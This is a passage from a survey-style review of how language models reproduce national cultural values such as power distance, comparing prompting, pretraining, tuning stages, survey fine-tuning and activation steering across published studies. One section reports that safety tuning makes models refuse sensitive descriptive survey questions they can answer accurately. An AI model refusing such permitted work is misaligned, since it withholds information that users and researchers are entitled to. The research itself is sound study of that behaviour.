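Age had a large effect too. Older Saudi personas scored 27.4 points higher on PDI than young ones, about three quarters of the national gap in English. Asseri and Asseri call such differences stereotyped, though they had no Saudi survey data by age to check them against.

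### Asking for a forecast

The way a prompt mentions a country also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the WVS, covering 13 countries and seven languages. In one version of the prompt, they changed only the language. In the others, they told the model that the user was from a particular country, asked it to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

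Wedgwood and colleagues measured how far each of the model's answers was from the distribution of people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared this with the distance when the model was asked the plain English question. The table shows how much closer the answers moved, with negative numbers for answers that moved away.

| | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
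| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translation again made little difference or moved answers further from the survey. Forecasts came closest for every model except Claude, for which role-play did equally well. The improvements are modest. GPT-5.4's English answers were 0.343 away from the survey, and its forecasts were 0.073 closer, about a fifth of that distance. The forecasts differed from the English answers by 0.261 on average, so much of the change did not bring them closer to the survey.

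Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gave only one answer per question and country. If people are evenly split between yes and no, a single answer can't get closer than 0.5 to the survey result. These figures therefore understate how well the models did. They also don't measure whether a model can predict how much people in a country disagree.

The 101 questions don't include a power distance or assertiveness scale. The gains were largest on religion, where countries differ in large and well-known ways, and small or negative on many questions about trust in institutions. Forecasts also helped much more for Jordan, Egypt, India and China than for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Qwen's forecasts for the last three countries were worse than its plain English answers. This pattern would be expected if the models had learned the broad contrasts between countries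 but few of the details.

Models built for a particular language did no better. When Jais, an Arabic model, predicted how people in three Arab countries would answer, its answers moved slightly away from theirs, while those of all four larger models moved closer.

### Knowledge, stereotype or memory?

A model whose answers move towards a country's score may have learned how people there tend to answer. It may also be using a stereotype, or working backwards from Hofstede's published scores, which are easy to find online.

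Stereotypes play some part in these answers. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini about its ideal job as a Dutch person, it described organizing bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama's answers as a Russian sometimes began with "Comrade". Stereotypes can still bring a country's average closer to the survey, because many point in roughly the right direction. But they also make the gaps between countries too large, as with GPT-5's Iranians and Americans, or make people within a country too similar.

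Llama 3.1's results in Luther and Brown's second study suggest how extreme this similarity can be. When it answered as a Chinese person, its PDI was 101.6. Subtracting the constant, 16.6, leaves exactly 85, or 35 × 1 + 25 × 2. The formula gives such a round number when all 50 simulated people choose the same answer to each question, as they almost certainly did. The simulated Japanese people had the same score. Training may cause some of this loss of variety, but a country prompt that draws out one typical citizen would have the same effect.

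There is less evidence that the models simply repeat published scores. If they did, they would put France above Japan on power distance and give Japan a very high score on masculinity (MAS), where its 95 is one of Hofstede's best-known results. Instead, the eight models averaged 41 on MAS when answering as Japanese people, lower than the 51 they averaged with no country named.

Researchers could better distinguish between these explanations by choosing cases where they predict different answers. For example, they could ask a model directly for France's PDI. If it replies 68 but scores 27 when it fills in the questionnaire as a French person, it can reproduce the published score but doesn't apply it to the questionnaire. GLOBE's "as is" items would provide another test, because managers in China and the United States described almost the same power distance. If a model's answers to those items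 describe China as much more hierarchical than the United States, they reflect a stereotype, or perhaps Hofstede's scores, rather than what GLOBE's managers reported.

New survey data would help rule out memory, because a model can't have memorized a wave of the WVS that came out after its training ended. To test whether a model captures the variety within a country, researchers could ask it to estimate what share of people would choose each option, separately for young and old or for managers and their staff, and compare its estimates with the real shares. A model that relies on a stereotype might get the national average right but would probably do badly on these groups.

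Researchers would still need to separate what a model knows from how it answers by default. If its forecasts for India are accurate but its ordinary answers to Indian users stay close to American ones, ignorance doesn't explain the leaning. If its forecasts also err toward American answers, ignorance explains at least part of it. GPT-5.4 partly fits the first case. Its forecasts came 0.073 closer to people's answers, but its answers to users who named their country came only 0.007 closer.

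## Do the leanings come from pretraining text or from preference tuning?

By default, language models usually choose the egalitarian option, even when they can predict that people in a named country would answer differently. Leanings like this may come from the pretraining text, from preference tuning, in which developers reward the answers that raters prefer, or from both. Supervised tuning, which trains a model on example answers, takes place between these two stages and gets less attention, but in several studies it changed models more than preference tuning did.

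### How web text could produce the leanings

Suppose many pages in the pretraining text describe a junior engineer who finds a mistake in her boss's design, and most of them recommend that she raise it politely. A model trained on these pages will give that advice a high probability, so it will tend to repeat it. On this account, the model leans egalitarian without anyone intending it to, and the leaning depends on who wrote the pages.

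Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, list each language's share of websites and its native speakers' share of the world's population. Here are six of their languages:

| Language | Share of websites | Native speakers' share of world population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 49.7% | 4.69% |
| German | 5.4% | 1.17% |
| Japanese | 4.5% | 1.47% |
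| Mandarin | 1.2% | 11.62% |
| Hindi | 0.04% | 4.32% |
| Hausa | 0.0001% | 0.67% |

English has more than a thousand times as many websites per native speaker as Hindi. Website counts are only a rough guide to a model's training text, because websites differ in length and developers filter the text. Many Indians write in English, so the Hindi count understates how much of the web comes from India.

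Even if every language had its fair share of the training text, that text wouldn't be a representative sample of its speakers. Kazemi and colleagues point out that the people who write most online content can differ from the rest of their country in age, class and gender. In countries with censorship, people may also avoid writing what they would tell an interviewer. GPT-4o's answers were furthest from the survey in countries such as Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. The democracy monitor Freedom House rates the last three "not free".

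Web text probably also understates hierarchy. An engineer who silently accepts her boss's figure leaves no text, while one who objects may write about it afterwards. Much writing about workplaces is also advice on how people should behave. In GLOBE's survey, managers in every society wanted less power distance ("should be") than they reported ("as is"). If web text is closer to the "should be" answers, a model could learn an egalitarian leaning even from a perfectly representative web. The same reasoning gives no clear prediction for assertiveness, because societies differ widely in how much of it they want.

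### How tuning could produce them without a cultural aim

In preference tuning, the developer turns the raters' choices into a reward, a number that is higher for the kind of answer they prefer. The developer usually also penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier self. In the ideal case, the result for any two answers A and B is

ln(P_A / P_B) after tuning = ln(P_A / P_B) before tuning + (r_A − r_B) / β

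where P is the probability of an answer, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Let A advise the engineer to raise the mistake and B advise her to leave it to her boss. Suppose the model is evenly split before tuning, so the first term is 0. If A's reward is 0.5 higher and β is 0.25, tuning adds 2. The odds become e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model gives the egalitarian advice 88% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the model.

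The formula also combines the two accounts. Its first term is the model's leaning before preference tuning, which comes from pretraining and supervised tuning, and its second term is the raters' contribution.

Little is known about who the raters are. Kazemi and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, where the company states that most of its alignment data was in English and that its safety measures mostly had a "US-centric point of view". American raters might well prefer advice that suits an American office, but none of the studies below compares raters from different countries.

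Guidelines could affect the leanings even if the raters came from all over the world. A developer who wants a polite assistant rewards answers that concede a point gracefully and avoid harsh words. A model that learns to treat users this way may advise the engineer to act the same way, which would make its advice less assertive. A developer who wants the assistant to respect users' choices rewards answers that help the engineer do what she thinks is right, and these endorse less hierarchy than answers that tell her to obey.

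Rewarding balance should instead move scores towards the midpoint of a scale, where an answer that credits both sides belongs. In LLM-GLOBE's open scenarios, both groups of models averaged close to the midpoint of 4 on assertiveness, as expected. But all eight models scored well below the midpoint on power distance, so balance can't be the whole explanation there. Guidelines can also push models towards hierarchy. A model that learns to respect local customs might tell a junior in a hierarchical office to keep quiet.

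### What each account predicts

| | If the leaning comes from pretraining text | If it comes from tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base models | They already lean egalitarian and gentle | They are near neutral or lean another way |
| Models tuned in other countries | They lean alike if they learned from similar text | They differ where raters or guidelines differ |
| Translated prompts | Answers move towards people who write in that language | The leaning stays much the same, if tuning in one language carries over to others |

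Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't show whether the leanings come from pretraining or tuning. The models' power distance scores are nearly the same, which would happen if they had learned from overlapping web text, but also if developers in both countries rewarded politeness and helpfulness. Translating the questions changed models' scores without bringing them closer to the survey, which counts against the simplest version of the pretraining account. However, that version depends on Chinese text being representative of Chinese people, which it may not be. The most informative comparison is therefore between a base model and its tuned versions.

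### More text goes with more accurate answers

Most studies of the pretraining account have compared accuracy across countries instead. Kazemi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-turbo 94 World Values Survey questions for 21 country-language pairs. The models answered in the local language as a citizen of the country. An answer, averaged over three runs, counted as an error if it differed from the human average by at least 50% of that average. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o.

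The way Kazemi and colleagues counted errors makes countries whose people tend to give low numbers seem harder to predict. If people average 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, a model's answer of 3 counts as wrong, but if they average 8, an answer of 5 counts as right, though it is three times as far off. Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin after finding an unusually high error rate for it. Mandarin's share of websites, 1.2%, is as large as Indonesian's, so something other than that share must explain its errors.

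Other studies find weaker links. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), models were more accurate for countries where more people use the internet, but internet use accounted for only 8% to 24% of the variation in error, depending on the model. National income accounted for slightly more, 11% to 27%. Rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides how much their people write online, so neither figure isolates the effect of text.

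In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies judged 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular setting. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of −0.52 to −0.77. But most of this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. The larger errors for less developed societies may therefore come partly from the difficulty of guessing unusual norms rather than from missing text.

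The models also underestimated the differences between societies, which were on average 43% to 49% as large in their estimates as in the surveys. GPT-5 did the opposite with Hofstede's questionnaire, greatly exaggerating the gap in power distance between Iranians and Americans. Perhaps the results differ because hierarchy in Iran is a familiar stereotype, while opinions about reading a newspaper are not.

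The models ranked societies much more accurately on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading, which fits the pretraining account well. Across the 15 behaviors, their accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people objected to the behavior as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity. If so, how well models learn a norm depends on whether anyone has written about it, as well as on how much text a country produces. Models might therefore be bad at learning unspoken rules about contradicting a boss.

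People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so comparing the two countries tests the role of language. None of the four models reproduced the surveyed difference between them, in English or in Arabic. A language that many countries share doesn't identify which country's norms a model should use.

When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest or second closest to their own estimates for the United States. But depending on the model, the actual answers from between 3 and 23 other societies were closer to these ratings than Americans' answers were. The default ratings are therefore "American" more in the sense of matching the models' estimates for the United States than of matching what Americans said.

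All of this concerns how accurately models describe countries. A model could lean towards equality or not, however much it knows about Hausa speakers. Eriksson and colleagues tested no base models, and they note that their results can't separate missing knowledge from a failure to draw it out.

### Base models and their tuned versions

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They measured which countries the models favored in disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. Each model chose which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. The researchers took the probabilities of the two answer letters, averaged them over both orders of listing the countries, and expressed the result in log-odds, where 0 is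 neutral.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most. Its base version scored −0.15 on favoring China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and its chat version scored +2.91, a change from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1. After post-training, all three Western models were less favorable to China, and three of the four Chinese models were more favorable. The fourth Chinese model, 01.AI's Yi, became slightly less favorable.

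Six of seven models is suggestive, but by the count alone it could be chance (p = 0.125). One of the six, GLM 4, is also doubtful because its released base version behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some instruction training. Without it, the count is five of six and p rises to 0.22. A test that accounts for the size of the changes gave p = 0.03 for all seven models, though Qwen contributed much of the average change.

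The base models were also less neutral than the paper's summary suggests. Excluding GLM, they scored between −0.73 and −0.15 on China. A score of −0.73 means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Mistral's base version put only 0.04% of its probability on the two answer letters, so its score is nearly meaningless.

Their data also contain a small piece of evidence for the pretraining account. All seven base models favored China more in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81, as one would expect if text in Chinese is more favorable to China. But the Chinese prompts imitated the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the models may have been responding to the style rather than the language.

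The paper's title attributes the change to humans, but comparing base and chat versions can't show whether raters, example answers or something else in post-training caused it. A model can also favor a country in a dispute without its answers reflecting that country's attitude to bosses. A developer may think carefully about how its model discusses the developer's own government but not about how the model advises junior engineers. That would explain why the developer's country matters in this study but poorly predicts power distance scores.

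In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) looked at which countries models mention. They asked questions that didn't name a place, such as what values shape family life, and told the model to choose a place. To compare base and tuned models, they used 1,320 English questions, rephrased as unfinished sentences that a base model could complete.

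The models spread their answers fairly evenly across countries before tuning but concentrated on the United States and Japan afterwards. The researchers measured the spread with normalized entropy, which is 1 if all countries come up equally often and 0 if only one does. It fell in seven of the eight models, for example from 0.78 to 0.66 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 9B it rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.71. Even so, six of the eight tuned models named more distinct countries than their base versions.

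Mentioning a country doesn't imply sharing its values. A model that often uses Japan to illustrate family life needn't reflect Japanese attitudes to authority. The same study found that models usually choose a country where people speak the language of the prompt. For Chinese prompts, 48% of the references were to Chinese-speaking places. But results from translated surveys suggest that a model can set its answer in China without answering as people there do.

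A base model that looks neutral may have no leaning, or it may have many that cancel out. It can continue a text by a Danish student or by a general, and their attitudes to rank will differ. Tuning makes one voice, the assistant's, the default. If that voice is egalitarian, both stages contributed to the leaning, because tuning selected the voice but the model could only have learned how such a person talks from its pretraining text.

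### Example answers often change more than raters do

A few developers publish a version of their model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see at which stage a change happens. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its OLMo models and for Tulu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. In the table, the last stage is usually reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

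| Measure and model | Base | After example answers | After preference tuning | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenness of country mentions, OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | – | 0.64 |
| Evenness of country mentions, OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | – | 0.71 |
| Spread of answers within countries, Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Refusals of sensitive questions, OLMo 3 32B | – | 9% | 19% | 36% |

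The first two rows come from Fernandez de Landa and colleagues. In both models, most of the change occurred during training on example answers, and later stages reversed little or only part of it.

The third row comes from *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, in which Ziaei (2026) had models predict how individual respondents in 12 countries answered six World Values Survey questions. Each prompt described the respondent in about 60 words. The measure is the standard deviation of the model's answers within a country divided by that of people's answers, so 1 is ideal. Supervised tuning cut this ratio from 1.22 to 0.59, while the share of exactly correct predictions rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%.

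Supervised tuning lowered the ratio from 1.21 in the base model to 0.81 for five rich Western countries, and from 1.22 to 0.43 for the other seven. Ziaei then tuned one Tulu 3 model further on survey answers from all 12 countries. Its predictions became more accurate, at 57.9%, but the ratio fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.11 for Nigeria, where the simulated respondents almost stopped disagreeing with one another.

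The base model's answers varied more than people's, but some of that variety was probably noise, because its average error was also larger than that of the tuned versions. The ratio also measures variety within countries rather than differences between them. If a model answered 3 for every Indian and 5 for every German, the ratio would be 0 for both countries, even though the model's answers differed between them.

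Both kinds of variety disappeared on the question of whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, rated from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries, and GPT-4o's answers didn't vary either. The real average was 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya. An answer of 1 is wrong as a prediction about Kenyans, though many people would want a chatbot to give it as its own view. This question is the closest the study comes to attitudes about power over others, but it concerns violence at home rather than rank.

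*Value Drifts* (2025) offers an explanation for the pattern in the first three rows. It found that supervised tuning set a model's values and that preference tuning on widely used datasets then changed them very little, apparently because the paired answers expressed similar values. The model can't learn to prefer one value over another from a choice between such answers. In the formula above, their rewards are nearly equal, so tuning adds almost nothing. With artificial pairs that differed sharply in values, preference tuning could override the values set by supervised tuning.

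If this holds for hierarchy, the people or models that wrote the example answers may matter more than the raters. A few thousand examples in which an assistant helps someone write a frank but courteous email to a manager could teach the model to favor that tone. When another model writes the examples, the new model can pick up its leanings, even if the two models' developers are in different countries.

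### Where later tuning does matter

Refusals follow a different pattern. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 864 survey questions for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. In OLMo 3 32B, refusals of these questions nearly quadrupled between supervised tuning and the final version. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

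They scored accuracy as

1 − |model's answer − human average| / (length of the scale)

so that 1 is a perfect match. On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 where people average 2.2 scores 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73.

Zahraei and colleagues also estimated what models would have answered if they hadn't refused. At the point where a refusal began, they read the probabilities of the numbered options and computed the expected answer. On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for openly given answers. The researchers conclude that tuning often blocks knowledge instead of erasing it. As further evidence, they could increase or reduce refusals by changing the model's internal numbers, and when they removed the refusal, the model gave the answer.

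The gap of 0.028 is small and is between different sets of questions, so the human average may just be easier to predict on the questions a model refuses. The gap was absent on the 788 questions that the researchers classed as moderately sensitive. They don't list bosses or obedience as targets of safety training, so blocked knowledge probably explains little about power distance. It could matter more for assertiveness if a question mentions aggression, as GLOBE's "should be" item does.

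On 11 of the 29 sensitive questions, models often refused but were accurate when they answered. They readily answered another nine, mostly about gender equality, but were wrong. Changing the prompt might help with the first group, but not with the second.

Tuning by a developer from the region didn't prevent refusals. ALLaM-7B, a model specialized in Arabic, had the largest gap between refusal rates for sensitive and harmless questions, at 37.6 percentage points. Prompts in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average, but the models may understand these languages less well, so the drop isn't clear evidence about their values.

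### The same kind of tuning, opposite effects

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that instruction tuning doesn't move every model the same way, so guidelines that reward helpfulness and respect for users don't always weaken deference. They built 318,720 test cases in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference and the model must side with one. In one case, a guest in India can wait for the host to begin the meal or start while the food is hot.

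After tuning, Llama 3.1 8B favoured personal preferences over custom much more often than its base version did, and Qwen 3 4B did so slightly more often. Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B moved towards custom, especially Mistral. The tuned models differed widely. In one comparison, Llama allowed the preference in about a third of cases and Mistral in fewer than 1%.

The developers' descriptions of training suggest a possible reason. Meta says it tuned Llama with human feedback for helpfulness and safety, which might teach a model to give more weight to a person's wishes. Mistral mentions little beyond training to follow instructions. Borah and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, and the developers' descriptions leave out most of what happened in training.

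The test doesn't measure power distance, because following a custom isn't the same as accepting hierarchy. One of the customs, entering a Finnish sauna without a swimsuit, doesn't involve rank, and in an egalitarian office the custom might be to contradict the boss. Some cases do involve rank, such as an Iranian scenario in which the custom is to greet elders first but the guest would rather talk to people her own age. A model chose the custom when the person receiving her was older, describing it as a deeply rooted tradition, and allowed the preference when that person was younger. Comparing base and tuned models only on cases like this would come much closer to measuring power distance.

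### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies measures power distance or assertiveness separately across training stages, and perhaps no study does. Their findings on related traits make it likely that post-training contributes a good deal to models' egalitarian answers, and that training on example answers contributes more than training on raters' preferences. But this is an inference from country mentions, survey predictions and value profiles, and training could affect attitudes toward hierarchy differently.

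Researchers could test this directly with OLMo 3 or Tulu 3. They would write perhaps 200 short workplace stories that stop just before a decision, each with two possible continuations. In half of the stories, a junior engineer either accepts a department head's figure because of his rank or questions it, and both continuations are worded equally gently. In the other half, she objects to a colleague of her own rank, either gently or forcefully. The stories would vary deference to rank and forcefulness separately, which most existing tests don't do.

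At every stage, the researchers would compute

L = ln P(she defers) − ln P(she objects)

after adjusting for the length of the continuations. This works with base models because they only have to continue a text. Most of them can't give usable ratings or choices, as STONIC's base models showed. Suppose L averaged −0.2 in the base model, −1.1 after supervised tuning and −1.3 after preference tuning. Supervised tuning would then account for 0.9 of the total change of 1.1. The tuned versions should also answer in their usual chat format, to check that the result doesn't depend on the story format.

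Such a comparison would show when the leaning appears but not why. To find the cause, researchers could borrow a design from *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). In that study, base models first received supervised tuning on 19,748 examples chosen to be neutral about values. Separate copies then received preference tuning, each on 4,000 pairs of answers for one of 49 values.

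Researchers would train three copies of the model on pairs of answers. The better answer would be more polite in the first copy's pairs, leave more of the choice to the user in the second's, and be more balanced in the third's. A control copy would learn from pairs that differ only in factual accuracy. The researchers would remove every pair about bosses, rank or conflict. If the politeness copy then made the engineer gentler with her colleague and the control copy didn't, a guideline with no cultural aim would have lowered assertiveness.

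The same method could test the raters' influence. American, Indian and Chinese raters would judge the same pairs under the same guidelines, and researchers would tune a separate copy of the model on each group's ratings. To test pretraining, researchers could train copies of the base model further on equal amounts of text by writers from different countries and measure L before any tuning. Each version would need several training runs, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance. Stories written by native speakers in each language would avoid translation problems.

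The results would apply only to open models. The companies behind the most popular chatbots generally don't release their base models or the versions between training stages, so only they could run the experiment on those systems.

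## Can models be moved towards a country's answers, and should they be?

Developers can try to change a model's leanings. The easiest method is to name a country in the prompt, but this often exaggerates the differences between countries, so researchers have also trained models on survey data and altered their internal numbers. A closer match to a country's answers is more useful if it carries over to new questions and to advice in the model's own words, and if the model still reflects disagreement within the country.

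### Training on survey answers turned into advice

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) made training data for 20 countries from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. (Two of them also ran the experiment on writing suggestions for Indians and Americans.) The team kept the 41 of the survey's 59 question groups that were about how people ought to behave or what they should aim for. They then gave a language model the answers, age, sex and education of 100 respondents per country. For each respondent and question group, the model wrote five requests for advice, each with one reply the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject.

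In one example, drawn from the answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike for better safety after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against striking and recommends official complaints, while the rejected reply favors the strike.

Agarwal and colleagues used these pairs to preference-tune a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries, with about 18,000 pairs per version. They tested the versions on LLM-GLOBE's 900 open scenarios, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. They measured each version's absolute error relative to its country's GLOBE scores, averaged over the nine dimensions.

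Training reduced this error for all five countries, by 15.7% for Japan, 27.7% for India and amounts in between for Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Averaged over the countries, the error fell on power distance and assertiveness, rose on humane orientation and barely changed on gender egalitarianism. The training data and the test come from different surveys, so this is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new questions and to open answers.

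The researchers also checked whether real survey answers were necessary, by training an Indian version on pairs written for invented personas:

| Training data for the Indian version | Error | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.304 | |
| About 5,000 pairs from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| About 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All pairs from survey answers | 0.943 | −27.7% |

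Survey answers helped more than invented personas, but the remaining error is large. By the same measure, the five countries' GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average, and the fully trained Indian version differs from India's profile by almost twice that.

The five trained versions also ended up very similar, differing by only 0.089 on average, which is 18% of the difference between the countries. This limits how much of India's gain can come from Indian answers specifically. Another country's version can have a larger error for India than the Indian version does, but only by as much as the two versions differ. If that difference is about 0.089, the other version's error for India is at most 1.032, so it would have achieved at least 0.272 of the 0.361-point gain, or three quarters, without any Indian data. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be a shift that all five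 versions share. Training on the preferred replies as example answers, instead of on pairs, preserved more of the difference between countries, up to 30%.

The meaning of a lower power distance error also depends on which GLOBE score is the target. Agarwal and colleagues call theirs the country's "ground-truth" score but don't specify whether it is the "as is" or the "should be" score. LLM-GLOBE uses "should be" scores as its baselines. If Agarwal and colleagues did too, their trained versions moved towards the flatter societies that managers wanted, and matching the hierarchy that managers reported would require a very different model.

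People also noticed a difference. In a blind comparison, 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged which of two replies was more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the trained version over the original was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The probability was lower, at 62% in India and 52% in Brazil, when the alternative was a version tuned on real people's choices between replies, using the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Evaluators saw only scenarios from the 36 where the automatic scores differed most, so the contrast would be weaker in ordinary use. About three quarters of the Indian evaluators were under 30.

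The training pairs preserved the variety of values within each country, but the tests compared only averages, so it is unknown whether the trained models can still express that variety.

### Fine-tuning for the groups a model describes worst

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried to correct models' answers for particular groups. They defined 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education, and asked models to rate from 1 to 10 how important God is to a member of each group. They measured error as the distance between the distribution of a model's answers and the distribution of people's answers. They then trained two models, each on about 1,000 answers from the five groups where its error was largest. These answers were to other World Values Survey questions, excluding those about religion.

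The worst five groups for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, were all American. Training reduced their average error by 16.8%, although it included no questions on religion. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik had learned cultural patterns that transfer between topics. The results for the other groups suggest something simpler:

| Groups | Number | Average change in Bielik's error |
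| --- | --- | --- |
| American, used in training | 5 | −16.8% |
| American, not used | 12 | +6.3% |
| Slovak | 23 | −10.4% |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% |

If Bielik had learned how Americans answer, the other American groups should have improved too, but six improved and six got worse. The pattern fits a general push of Bielik's answers towards higher numbers. Slovaks average 6.4 on this question, close to the Americans' 6.7, so the push helped them too. Chinese people average 2.8, and the five worst groups after training were all older Chinese people. The average change across all 58 groups that weren't used in training was small and not statistically significant, so reporting only this average would have hidden the damage.

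The same method failed for Qwen3 4B. Its worst groups were Chinese, and training on their answers raised their average error by 13.9%.

This is weak evidence of a gain on new questions, since there was only one test question and it wasn't about hierarchy. A general push towards higher numbers would lower a model's GLOBE "as is" score for power distance, because four of the five items are reverse-scored. Czolgowski and Iyasele didn't test open answers. Their method is unlikely to teach a model about disagreement within a group, because each training example gave only the group's most common answer.

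### Steering a model's internal numbers

A researcher can also change a model's answers while it runs, without further training. Dang and colleagues fed a model the same dilemma twice, once followed by the secular option and once by the traditional one, and subtracted one set of internal numbers from the other. The average difference over many dilemmas is a direction, v. When the model answers a new dilemma, they add a multiple of it at a few layers of the network:

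h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of internal numbers at one layer and α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α pushes the model towards the traditional side. Dang and colleagues tested three small models with the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. Steering combined with a detailed country profile in the prompt brought the models' choices significantly closer to the target in 11 of 12 cases.

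The main side effect was spillover between the two axes of the World Values Survey map. When Dang and colleagues steered along one axis, the models moved 72% to 81% as far along the other, and up to 88% as far in workplace dilemmas. Some spillover is realistic, because the axes correlate at 0.47 across countries.

A more serious problem for power distance is that only one of the five survey questions behind the traditional direction concerns respect for authority. The others concern God, abortion, national pride and whether children should learn obedience and faith. A developer who used this direction to make workplace advice more deferential would probably also make the model more opposed to abortion. Researchers could avoid this by computing a narrower direction from pairs of answers that differ only in deference to rank.

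Steering with a country profile also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test. In one version, Gemma fell from 60.8% to 53.0%, while the other two models lost 2 to 3 points. The test dilemmas were new, but they came from the same ten survey questions as the dilemmas used to compute the direction. The models only chose between two options, so the effect on written advice is unknown. The effect on variety within a country is also unknown.

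### Simulating a population

The method with the best results on variety leaves the model unchanged. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned real people's answers to the questions behind the World Values Survey map into short descriptions of each person's values. A model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results. This reduced the error for most combinations of model and country, with the largest improvements for places such as Ghana. Adding the person's nationality helped only a little, so the descriptions of values already contained most of the useful information.

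The simulated answers still varied less than people's. To correct this, the researchers adjusted the probabilities:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · e^(βr_k)

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, r_k is the option's number and q_k is the new probability. A value of T above 1 spreads the answers out, and the researchers choose β to keep the average the same. Suppose a model gives options 1 to 5 probabilities of 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10%, an average of 3.84. Using T = 2 alone would lower the average to 3.58, and β corrects this. After the adjustment, the variety in the model's answers closely matched the variety in people's answers, including on questions that Abels and colleagues hadn't used to choose T.

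This method could help estimate how a population would answer a new survey question. It is less useful for a chatbot, which has to give one person one reply. Abels and colleagues also didn't test it on open-ended answers.

Survey answers may also be the wrong target for advice. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset collected from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a values questionnaire, then ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations. Their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because a language model matched the values people named to the questionnaire's categories and may have made errors.

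People's priorities also varied with the topic. They gave conformity more weight than independence on questions of law and rights, but gave it much less weight on personal life choices. A model could therefore match people's questionnaire answers and still give advice they would reject. PLURAL's gains don't rule this out, because its target was also a questionnaire score.

### Matching the user's country

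Even if these methods worked perfectly, developers would still have to decide whether to use them. Suppose the junior engineer works in India, where Hofstede's PDI is 77, and asks a chatbot whether to contradict her department head about the snow load.

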